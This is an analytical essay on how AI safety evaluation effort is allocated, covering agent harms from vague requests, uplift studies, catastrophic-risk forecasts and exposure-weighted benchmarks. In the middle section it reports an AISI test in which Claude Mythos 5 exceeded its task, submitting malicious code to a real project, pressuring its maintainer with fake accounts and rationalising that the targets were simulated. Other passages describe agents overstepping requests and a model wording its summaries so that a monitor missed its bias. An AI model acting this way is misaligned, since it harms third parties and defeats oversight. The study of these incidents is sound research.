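Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer. They searched for innocent requests that led the agents to do serious harm, rather than varying clarity in fixed steps. In one task, a user wants to set up a limited-privilege account that can log in remotely. After a small change to the wording, the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, weakening the security of everything on it.

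The search started from 66 ordinary computer tasks. A language model proposed a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and reworded the request to make that harm more likely. The agent carried out the new request, and other models judged the result. If they found no harm, the first model reworded the request again, for up to ten rounds. Automatic checks rejected wordings that were unrealistic or asked for the harm. When GPT-5 did the rewording, Claude Haiku 4.5 caused harm for 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. The judge rated the harm as high or critical for about one starting point in ten.

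As a control, the researchers ran each original task five times with Haiku and with OpenAI's Operator, and kept only tasks in which the agent did no harm. For Haiku, 58 of the 66 tasks passed. The researchers didn't apply this filter to a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.5.

This control is lopsided, because the original wording had five chances to cause harm and the search had up to ten. Suppose wording made no difference and every run had the same chance *p* of going wrong. Then

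(1 − *p*)⁵ = 58/66, so *p* ≈ 2.5%

and ten further runs would produce at least one harm in

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ ≈ 23%

of cases. The search succeeded far more often. When people checked a sample of the harms that the judge had reported, they confirmed 79.5%. Reducing the Haiku results by that proportion leaves about 48% to 58%, still more than twice what luck would explain.

The wording therefore mattered, but these percentages don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the search targeted bad cases. Some of the new wordings also gave the agent too much freedom rather than too little information. The problem also occurred in agents that weren't used in the search. The researchers tried 117 wordings whose harmful results people had confirmed, running each one three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35.0% to 53.8% of the wordings caused harm at least once.

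### From a missing detail to lost data

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old branch of a project that has four branches, without saying which one they mean. The agent finds one that seems to fit, treats that guess as the user's wish, and deletes it. If somebody else has a copy of the branch, fixing the mistake takes a few minutes, but otherwise the work may be gone.

Ji and colleagues found this pattern in the logs of their runs. The agents were competent with the tools, but they inferred a plausible target from whatever was nearby instead of checking which one the user meant. The average damage from a request depends on three things:

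expected damage = chance of acting × chance of a wrong action × damage that remains after recovery

Vague instructions make an agent's actions more likely to be mistakes. A careful agent would compensate by acting less often when a mistake could do more harm, but these agents barely did. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Researchers tested only these two levels of risk, so a more alarming description might have had more effect.

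The damage also depends on what the agent can reach. On tasks that involved a single object, such as a branch or a file, agents went further than necessary in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the kind of task. The rate was 59.8% when agents controlled live software and web traffic, and 77.2% when they managed computing capacity and monitoring. In those tasks a single setting can affect many systems, so an agent trying to change one thing can easily change others.

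Keeping PocketOS's backups where the agent couldn't reach them, for example, would have reduced the damage without making the request any clearer.

### Asking, acting narrowly and acting broadly

The agent with four branches could ask which one the user means. It could also act narrowly, for instance by listing the branches and preparing a command without running it, or act broadly and delete every branch that looks old. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested differed greatly in how often they asked.

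| Model and coding agent | Asked | Did only the right thing | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |

Haiku in Claude Code overstepped much less often than DeepSeek, but it also completed fewer tasks correctly. Both overstepped about 1.26 times for every task they did correctly, so Haiku's caution reduced oversteps and correct completions in the same proportion. This comparison is unfair to Haiku because its runs ended when it asked a question, and with an answer it could have completed many of those tasks correctly.

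A narrow action is safe only if the agent can undo it or knows the target. An agent that deletes only one branch may still delete the wrong one. A plan or a trial run avoids that risk, but it can leave the user with neither a finished task nor a question to answer. Codex-5.1-mini ended 25.7% of its runs in OpenCode this way. In OpenAI's own Codex software, the same model asked questions about three times as often as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, in which case developers could get a model to ask more often without retraining it.

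Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, which makes sense because a question like "Which branch?" is easy to think of. They were worse at asking about other gaps. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 42.0% of runs when mistakes would stay contained and in 47.1% when they could spread, a small difference given the stakes. It asked in 63.1% of runs when the intended action was at the second-vaguest level, but in only 49.6% at the vaguest level.

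Huang and colleagues estimated how much the agents' questions would have helped if users had answered them. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same agent's average result on the fully specified version of the task. For example, suppose an agent fails a vague task three times, asks a question in one of those runs, and succeeds in two of three runs of the clear version. Its estimated success rate on the vague task is (0 + 0 + 2/3) / 3, or 22%.

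By this method, the rate at which agents finished a task without breaking a restriction rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. Agents seldom asked about missing restrictions, perhaps because they had no reason to suspect that any existed. The estimates are optimistic because they assume complete answers and ignore any restrictions that the agent broke before it asked.

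Asking too often also causes problems. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests for permission to run a command, and Anthropic worries that people stop reading them. A specific question such as "Which branch?" may hold attention better, because a user can't answer it by clicking yes. Caution also leaves work undone. The two Haiku agents took no action in about 35% of runs in which the request named the target, although some of those requests were vague in other ways.

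None of the three experiments had real users, so they can't show how many harmful commands people approve once they are tired of prompts. Whether an agent should ask also depends on how long a mistake takes to repair. If a guess has a 75% chance of being wrong and a mistake takes an hour to repair, guessing leads to an average of 45 minutes of repairs, so a two-minute question is worth asking. If the repair takes one minute, the agent might as well guess.

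### An attack that more information did not stop

AI agents can also cause harm for reasons unrelated to missing details in their instructions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

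In the worst case, the AI system submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. That could make the attack look like an honest mistake by an agent that didn't know the people were real. In its first report, quoted by the software developer Willison, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised this.

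In a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. During long tasks, a model's earlier work is condensed into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. They then let the model carry on, while a simulator responded to its commands so that nobody could get hurt.

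Even with 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. Yet with about four, when they asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. The model therefore attacked even though it had the relevant information and could draw the right conclusion from it.

The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the target wasn't real. Honest confusion should sometimes produce errors in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model may have been using motivated reasoning, finding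 excuses for what it was already doing.

When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This result could support the view that unclear instructions are to blame, since a clear one prevented most of the attacks. But an instruction can work without supplying new information, just as a speed-limit sign slows drivers who already know the limit. An agent that learns which branch to delete has gained a fact it needed, whereas Mythos 5 was told not to do something it already described as harmful and out of bounds when asked.

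Almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't attack a stranger's software to pass a test. The July attack therefore broke a clear but unenforced rule, since the model had an open internet connection and no filter to stop it. Anthropic also treated the attack as misconduct rather than confusion, and its assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, so false information may have played a larger part in those.

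Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in separate simulations, OpenAI's model made unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

A replay is still a simulation, and a model that notices this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it so often recognised them as simulated. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, perhaps partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested. AISI points out that the public doesn't have access to models under the conditions of the July test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

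### How much of the claim about harm this supports

The experiments directly support only the finding that underspecified instructions cause more harm per request, which is one part of the claim that harm concentrates in unclear situations. The evidence is strong for coding agents, because Ji and colleagues changed only the wording and the rate of mistakes rose severalfold.

Whether vague instructions also cause most of the total harm depends on how common they are. Let *v* be the share of requests with the vaguest kind of target, and suppose that the rest name their target. Using the rates above, the vague requests account for most changes to the wrong object if

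44.7% × *v* > 6.8% × (1 − *v*)

which is true when *v* is more than about 13%. That doesn't seem like a high bar, since people often rely on an assistant to know what they mean. But nobody has measured the real share. In practice, users also supply context, stop some commands and keep backups, so neither rate can be carried straight over to real work. And the calculation covers only one kind of mistake by one kind of system. It leaves out fraud and fake images, which make up so many of the recorded incidents.

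The experiments provide almost no evidence about contested rules, because each benchmark task had an intended outcome that the user could have stated and hardly anyone would dispute. An AI system can find out which branch a user wants to delete by asking, but one user's answer can't settle how much affection a companion chatbot should show.

Evaluators can score how agents act in unclear situations, which undermines one excuse for neglecting them. Ji and colleagues specified the correct outcome in advance and withheld part of it from the agent, so they could check every action with a program instead of a human or a language model. Other evaluators could copy this design. Finding cases can also be inexpensive. Jones and colleagues produced their 361 starting points for a few hundred dollars, although running the agents cost extra.

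## When is it right to test where little harm has been recorded?

Evaluators can test unclear situations, but that doesn't mean they should test clear ones less to do so. Developers test heavily for help with weapons, even though incident databases contain far more cases of fraud than of weapon-making. This is a mistake only if recorded harm is a good guide to where tests are useful, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

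### Few incidents can mean that safeguards work

Testing prevents harm when a developer acts on a bad result. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

It is harder to show that these safeguards stopped any attacks. The models might not have helped attackers much anyway, or attackers might have been unable to get the materials. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

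If attacks would be rare even without safeguards, a lack of attacks is almost no evidence either way. Suppose that unguarded chatbots would lead to one attack every 50 years on average. The chance of five years without an attack is then

e^(−5/50) ≈ 90%

If safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, the average becomes one every 500 years, and the chance rises to

e^(−5/500) ≈ 99%

Five years without a recorded case are therefore hardly any evidence about the safeguards. Safeguards against common harms are much easier to judge. If an unguarded system would cause 100 cases a year and a guarded one causes 10, one year's count is enough to tell them apart.

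Better evidence comes from places where the safeguard is missing. For example, motorcyclists' death rates rose after US states weakened their helmet laws. Fake nude images allow a rough comparison of this kind for AI, because most reputable closed models refuse to make them while tools built on open models produce them in large numbers. Many people clearly want these images, so if a closed model produces few of them, its safeguards are probably part of the reason.

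For weapons, the comparison will take longer. Developers can't recall an open model after releasing it, so versions without safeguards will stay in circulation. If attacks stayed rare for decades while capable models without safeguards were freely available, the safeguards on closed models probably weren't what was stopping attackers. But waiting for that evidence would mean risking the attacks that safeguards are meant to prevent.

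Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide an answer sooner, but public records omit many of the relevant ones. When a chatbot refuses to help a would-be poisoner, the refusal usually isn't recorded in the AI Incident Database. Companies could count refused requests in their own logs, but the total would include students, novelists and people who were only curious about how the chatbot would respond. It would be more useful to know how many of the people refused had also taken another step towards an attack, such as ordering materials.

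A near miss can also show that a hazard is real without showing how well a safeguard works. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, but the usual safeguards were off. Measuring how much the safeguards matter would require the same runs with them on.

Experiments can address the question without waiting for an attack. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring "uplift", the extent to which a model makes people better at doing something harmful. One group attempts a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, another also has the model, and the model attempts the task alone. The main result is a ratio:

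uplift = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A fourth group could use the model with its safeguards on. If people with the unguarded model do no better than people with a search engine, the safeguard has nothing to prevent, at least on that task, and testing it looks like wasted effort. If the unguarded group does much better than the search engine group and the guarded group doesn't, the safeguard is working.

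Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, compared with a control group. They are the most direct way to tell whether little harm has been recorded because testing helped prevent it or because there was little danger to begin with, but few good ones exist. Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffer from small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

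The ratio is also unreliable when success is rare. If none of 50 people complete a task without the model and one of 50 completes it with the model, the uplift is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny, but in a study this small the result could be due to one participant's luck.

Without better experiments, people rely on expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Those who rated weapons and cyberattacks put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 12% if they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These experts therefore expect further precautions to help, but the 21% already includes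 the effect of today's precautions, so it isn't an estimate of the risk without any.

### Disasters with no incidents to count

AI has never killed a million people in one catastrophe, so the incident record can't show how likely that is. The usual way to compare such a risk with everyday harm is to calculate the expected loss:

expected loss = chance of the event × average loss if it happens

Suppose one kind of AI harm kills 200 people every year, or 1,000 in five years, and a catastrophe that has never happened would kill 1 million. The table shows how the two compare depending on the chance of the catastrophe. All these numbers are invented.

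| Chance of catastrophe in five years | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Compared with the frequent harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | One tenth |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Equal |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 times |

The frequent harm deserves more concern under the first row's estimate, but the catastrophe deserves far more under the last row's. Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to say which estimate is right.

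Published estimates differ even more than the rows of the table. Saeri and colleagues compare their panel's answers with forecasting tournaments that put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of the gap comes from how catastrophe was defined. The tournaments set the threshold at around 800 million deaths, while the panel's was 1 million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

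These definitions can reverse the conclusion. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is 80,000 expected deaths, so even someone who accepts the tournaments' lowest figure could prioritise catastrophe. But a 21% chance of catastrophe can't be multiplied by a million deaths if the catastrophe might be purely financial. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticises companies for choosing such thresholds without rigorous justification, and warns that a developer could argue for a higher one to make its system look less risky.

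The panel's estimates are also suspiciously high. Even with pragmatic measures in place, it gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. Some experts may have been reluctant to give very small numbers, or a few very high answers may have raised the averages.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such figures shouldn't guide public policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so their estimates are guesses. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more,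 while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

A forecaster's past accuracy doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust their estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that exposing this flaw with one common scoring rule would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on elections and still overestimate the risk of extinction by a large factor.

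This objection is stronger against banning something because of a numerical estimate than against testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing open models. Testing restricts nobody and may supply some of the missing evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even without a precise probability, researchers can ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would help under many assumptions. The objection does mean that a table like the one above can't establish that catastrophes deserve exactly ten times as much testing. And if any chance counts, however tiny, a large enough imagined loss will outweigh any other harm.

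Bengio and colleagues call the choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

People who give priority to catastrophic risks want much more than tests. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years.

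Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replies that AI is already causing harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, the business professor Ethan Mollick thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but fears they will talk about nothing else while AI changes jobs and schools. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses AI executives of using future threats to shift attention from current harm.

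People who fear catastrophe have a good argument for testing early, because an extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Their critics are right that present harm is certain and that attention is limited. But AlgorithmWatch's accusation is about executives' motives, and a risk can be real even if talking about it is convenient for someone. Press attention also isn't the same as testing effort. Few of the agent benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed focus on autonomy and control, so testing for catastrophe hasn't crowded out other testing in that field.

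### Some catastrophic risks have no clear test

People sometimes mistake the case for testing catastrophic risks for a case for testing where the answers are clear. Weapons fit both fairly well, because an evaluator can say in advance that a result would be bad if people with the model completed a dangerous step much more often than people without it.

Deception has no criterion as good as this. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the field doesn't yet have examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or strategically deceptive. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead doesn't, because it is only following an instinct.

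It is often hard to tell whether an AI model is deceiving deliberately, like the poker player, or without intent, like the opossum. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model started describing applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. The monitor missed this, but the model may not have planned to fool anyone. Training may just have reinforced a habit of phrasing.

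Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a part. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) similarly criticizes tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it, and recommends monitoring incidents in real use. This evidence would be more realistic, but Smith and colleagues warn that real cases are often at least as hard to label, because the model's behavior has more possible explanations.

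Loss of control is even harder to specify. Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find human extinction plausible in such a scenario. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts don't agree on which abilities would be enough, and there is no established threshold for when a model is risky enough to require safeguards.

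Hardly anyone disputes the rule that an AI system shouldn't deceive its developers or escape their control, but there is uncertainty about whether a particular behaviour counts as doing so. Evaluators have put a lot of work into these risks despite the unreliable labels, which suggests they don't only test what is easy to mark.

### What a test of the model can't fix

More testing may be the wrong response to some unclear situations. If people disagree about how affectionate a companion chatbot should be, a benchmark can measure its affection but can't determine the right amount. A time limit, an age limit, a complaints service or a law might help its users more.

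System safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex and partly automated systems, supports this view. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. The first is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For example, a crime-prediction program could pass every fairness test while the officers using it still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police too heavily. Data from those arrests might then go into the program's next version.

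Dobbe also discusses the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway in 2016 while Autopilot was on. The system couldn't identify the lorry, and a test of the vision software might have revealed this. But US investigators also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla could have addressed that by making the car check on the driver more often, or by limiting Autopilot to places where a vision error wouldn't be dangerous.

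Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and a risk classification system played a part. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. A more accurate system would have led to fewer false accusations, but the families still wrongly accused would have needed a fair way to challenge the decision, and improving the model could not have provided one.

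Leveson's approach gives four conditions for keeping a system safe. The second column below illustrates how they might apply to a companion chatbot.

| Condition | What it could mean for a companion chatbot |
|---|---|
| A goal, including safety limits | The company decides that the app must not make users more isolated |
| A way to act | The app can suggest a break or put the user in touch with a person |
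| A way to observe | The company can notice that someone's use has risen steadily for months |
| A model of the process | The company understands how long-term use affects different people |

A test of short conversations could check whether the chatbot suggests a break when it should. People would still have to choose the goal, and the test would reveal little about what happens to someone over five months.

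Parts of a system that each pass their own tests might also cause harm through the way they interact, as at Kenwood High School, where reviewers cancelled the alert and the police came anyway. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies one of Leveson's methods to advanced AI systems, which include input filters, monitoring, identity checks and incident procedures.

Testing is only part of safety, even for dangers that are easy to specify. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash when tested. Manufacturers do test for bird strikes, but that is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues criticise much AI safety work for focusing mainly on checking, just before release, whether a finished model misbehaves.

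Model tests cannot measure several of the risks that worry experts most. Prompting a model cannot show, for example, whether AI will leave a few companies with too much power. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, even with pragmatic measures. Three of those risks were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

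This argument can go too far, because many unclear situations include something evaluators can measure. Smith and colleagues note that chatbots may amplify delusions in vulnerable users by flattering and agreeing with them. Researchers can readily measure this sycophancy, and developers can probably reduce it through training, without first settling every question about companionship.

The alternatives to testing are also weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring of AI systems after release as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised. Companies disclose little about how people use their products, and developers can't monitor an open model running on somebody else's computer. If evaluators rely on monitoring to catch harm from companion chatbots, it may go unnoticed.

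### Do methods spread from clear cases to hard ones?

Another defence of testing clear cases is that they give researchers a place to start. Researchers who learn to build good tests where everyone agrees on the answers may later be able to apply the same methods to harder cases. Much of science works this way, but there is little evidence that this is happening in AI safety.

Nobody can yet check whether a deception detector built using simple cases, such as a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, would also catch a model that is scheming against its developers. Smith and colleagues argue that checking this requires confirmed examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim that such a detector would fail. A developer would also find it hard to justify delaying a release because of an alarm from a detector that might only recognise the simple cases.

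Vaccaro and colleagues face the same problem with weapons, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real one. They propose using safe substitute tasks, but only after showing that results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks. They suggest, for example, that the prediction should explain more than 25% of the variation. That threshold is low, since it could leave almost three quarters unexplained, and applying results from the similar tasks to an actual weapon would still require a large assumption. They also think findings about how people use AI for legitimate work don't readily apply to malicious tasks.

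Good results on simple tests don't guarantee good results on harder ones. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, did much worse in long conversations about suicide and self-harm than on single messages. But the testing method also worked on the longer conversations, because Anthropic was able to score them and find the problem.

Tests of underspecified instructions are the best example of a method spreading from clear cases to less clear ones. Ji and colleagues scored responses to vague requests with the same kind of program that most agent benchmarks use for clear requests. This worked because each vague request still had a right answer. A request for more affection from a chatbot may not have one, and there is no comparable success with contested rules.

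Vague requests would therefore be a good test of how well methods transfer. Researchers could develop a language-model grader on requests that name their target, then measure how often the unchanged grader agrees with the known answers when the target is vague. If its accuracy fell sharply, it would be hard to trust on companion conversations, which have no agreed answers to check it against.

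## How could evaluation effort be reallocated?

To shift testing towards where harm occurs, an evaluator needs to know how much harm each kind of failure causes and how much of that harm further testing would prevent. Ordinary benchmark scores measure neither. Usage data, health surveys, hospital records and incident reports can provide rough estimates of the harm. Hardly anyone has measured how much of it further testing would prevent, though this can change the best division of effort just as much.

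### Weighting failures by exposure

The cheapest change needs no new tests. An evaluator can weight existing results by how often people make such requests, as Yu and colleagues did for Claude 3 Haiku. Besides self-harm and hate, they covered two commoner categories, violence and sexual content, but the main table of the paper gets these two wrong. It lists a refusal rate of 80.6% for violence and extremism, which made up 0.79% of real queries. That gives

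(1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 = 0.0015

but the printed result is 0.0115. For sexual content, the listed figures give

(1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090

but the printed result is 0.0012. The paper's appendix shows why. The refusal rates and results of the two categories had changed places in the main table, while the prevalences stayed put. With everything in the right row, the formula works:

| Category | Refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
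|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

Hardly anyone would want to divide evaluation effort in proportion to the last column, because 90% of it would go to sexual content and less than 0.1% to self-harm. Many sexual requests presumably come from adults who want an explicit story, and people disagree about whether a chatbot should write one, whereas a bad reply about self-harm can lead to a death. The two categories would deserve equal effort only if a self-harm failure were about 1,000 times as serious as a sexual one.

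Exposure weighting can also change which model looks safer. It preserves model rankings within a category but not necessarily when the categories are added up, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves rankings. Claude 3 Opus refused slightly more of the whole benchmark than Haiku (84.4% against 82.7%). But it refused fewer sexual requests, and its estimated total for the four categories is about 2,000 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, against Haiku's 1,280.

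These estimates assume that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test requests on the same topic. The test requests came from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose prompts were mostly written by a language model, and they may be much blunter than what people type.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that avoids this assumption. Researchers take recent conversations, strip out identifying details, and remove the old model's reply. The new model then writes its own reply, which the researchers check for bad behaviour. The sample reflects how common each kind of request is, so nobody has to estimate prevalence separately. In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of the change 92% of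 the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts and 50% for random guessing.

Replays could also provide the first real measurement of failures per exposure for unclear situations, which the experiments with vague instructions did not provide. Coders could label a sample of replayed requests as clear, contested or underspecified, then measure how common each kind is in ordinary use and how often the model fails on it.

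A replay can show the new model's next reply but not where the conversation would have gone afterwards, because the earlier messages come from a conversation with the old model. Replays also miss failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), an online summary. A service that handled a billion messages a day could have almost 5,000 failures of one kind every day and still be below that rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents replays as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests.

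Any such estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, the next adds other replies that should have been refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish. The gap between models changes with the definition, so a company could pick the one that makes its product look best.

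### Adding severity and population data

Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. Some of the simulated teenagers state their problem outright, while others hint at it, put it into a role-play, or reveal it over several messages.

The researchers first estimate how many conversations of each kind a chatbot has in a month:

conversations = teenagers who ask AI for mental-health advice × conversations per teenager × the chatbot's reach × share of teenagers with the problem

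They put the first number at 5.4 million, assume the second, and take the other two from surveys. The share with each problem comes from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, in which American high-school students report such things as suicide attempts. The researchers then calculate what they call the potential-harm burden:

burden = conversations × average of (severity × shortfall)

Severity is measured on a four-level clinical scale, which experts converted into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one case at the top level counts as much as ten at the second-lowest. The shortfall is how far the reply falls below good practice on five skills on which clinicians assess therapists, such as building trust and responding to what the young person said.

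Yu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the burden of Claude Sonnet 5 for suicide attempts that caused an injury. This difference mostly reflects how many teenagers use each model.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT ÷ Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach among teenagers | 59% | 3% | 20 |
| Conversations per month | 46,200 | 2,300 | 20 |
| Burden | 15,900 | 1,200 | About 14 |
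| Burden per conversation | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.7 |

Claude's estimated burden per conversation is roughly one and a half times GPT's. The difference may not mean much, since 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the "good" threshold. But the comparison does show that one model can have a much larger total burden than another without being worse per conversation.

The Gemini 3.6 Flash row in the published table doesn't fit the formula. The GPT and Claude rows both imply about 78,000 relevant conversations a month across all chatbots, so Gemini's reach of 10% should give about 7,800, but the table lists 14,000. Either the reach or the count must be wrong, so Gemini's burden, supposedly 7 times Claude's, is unreliable too.

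A parent choosing a chatbot should care about the burden per conversation, but someone deciding where to send evaluators should care more about the total burden. A 10% improvement in GPT's replies would remove about 1,590 units of burden, more than making Claude's replies perfect would.

The weakest part is the assumption that teenagers discuss each problem with a chatbot in proportion to how many of them have it. A girl who has attempted suicide might talk to a chatbot about it every night or never mention it to anyone. Yu and colleagues present their results as illustrations of possible exposure, not counts of harm. Developers could replace the assumption with figures from their own logs.

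Where money is a fair measure of harm, court records can supply the severity. In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users:

0.6% × 1% × 0.2% × 3.6 million queries × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

The percentages are the model's failure rate, the share of queries that try to get around its safeguards, and the share of violations that end in litigation. The last factor is a typical award in American copyright cases. The researchers round each factor to a power of ten and get $10,000.

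The typical award understates the average, however, because the researchers took the mean on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to a few enormous awards. If awards follow the bell curve that their figures suggest on that scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. Estimates of harm from injuries and suicides can easily go wrong in the same way, because a few terrible cases can account for most of the harm. The expected cost also covers only what the company pays, so it leaves out harm to victims who never sue.

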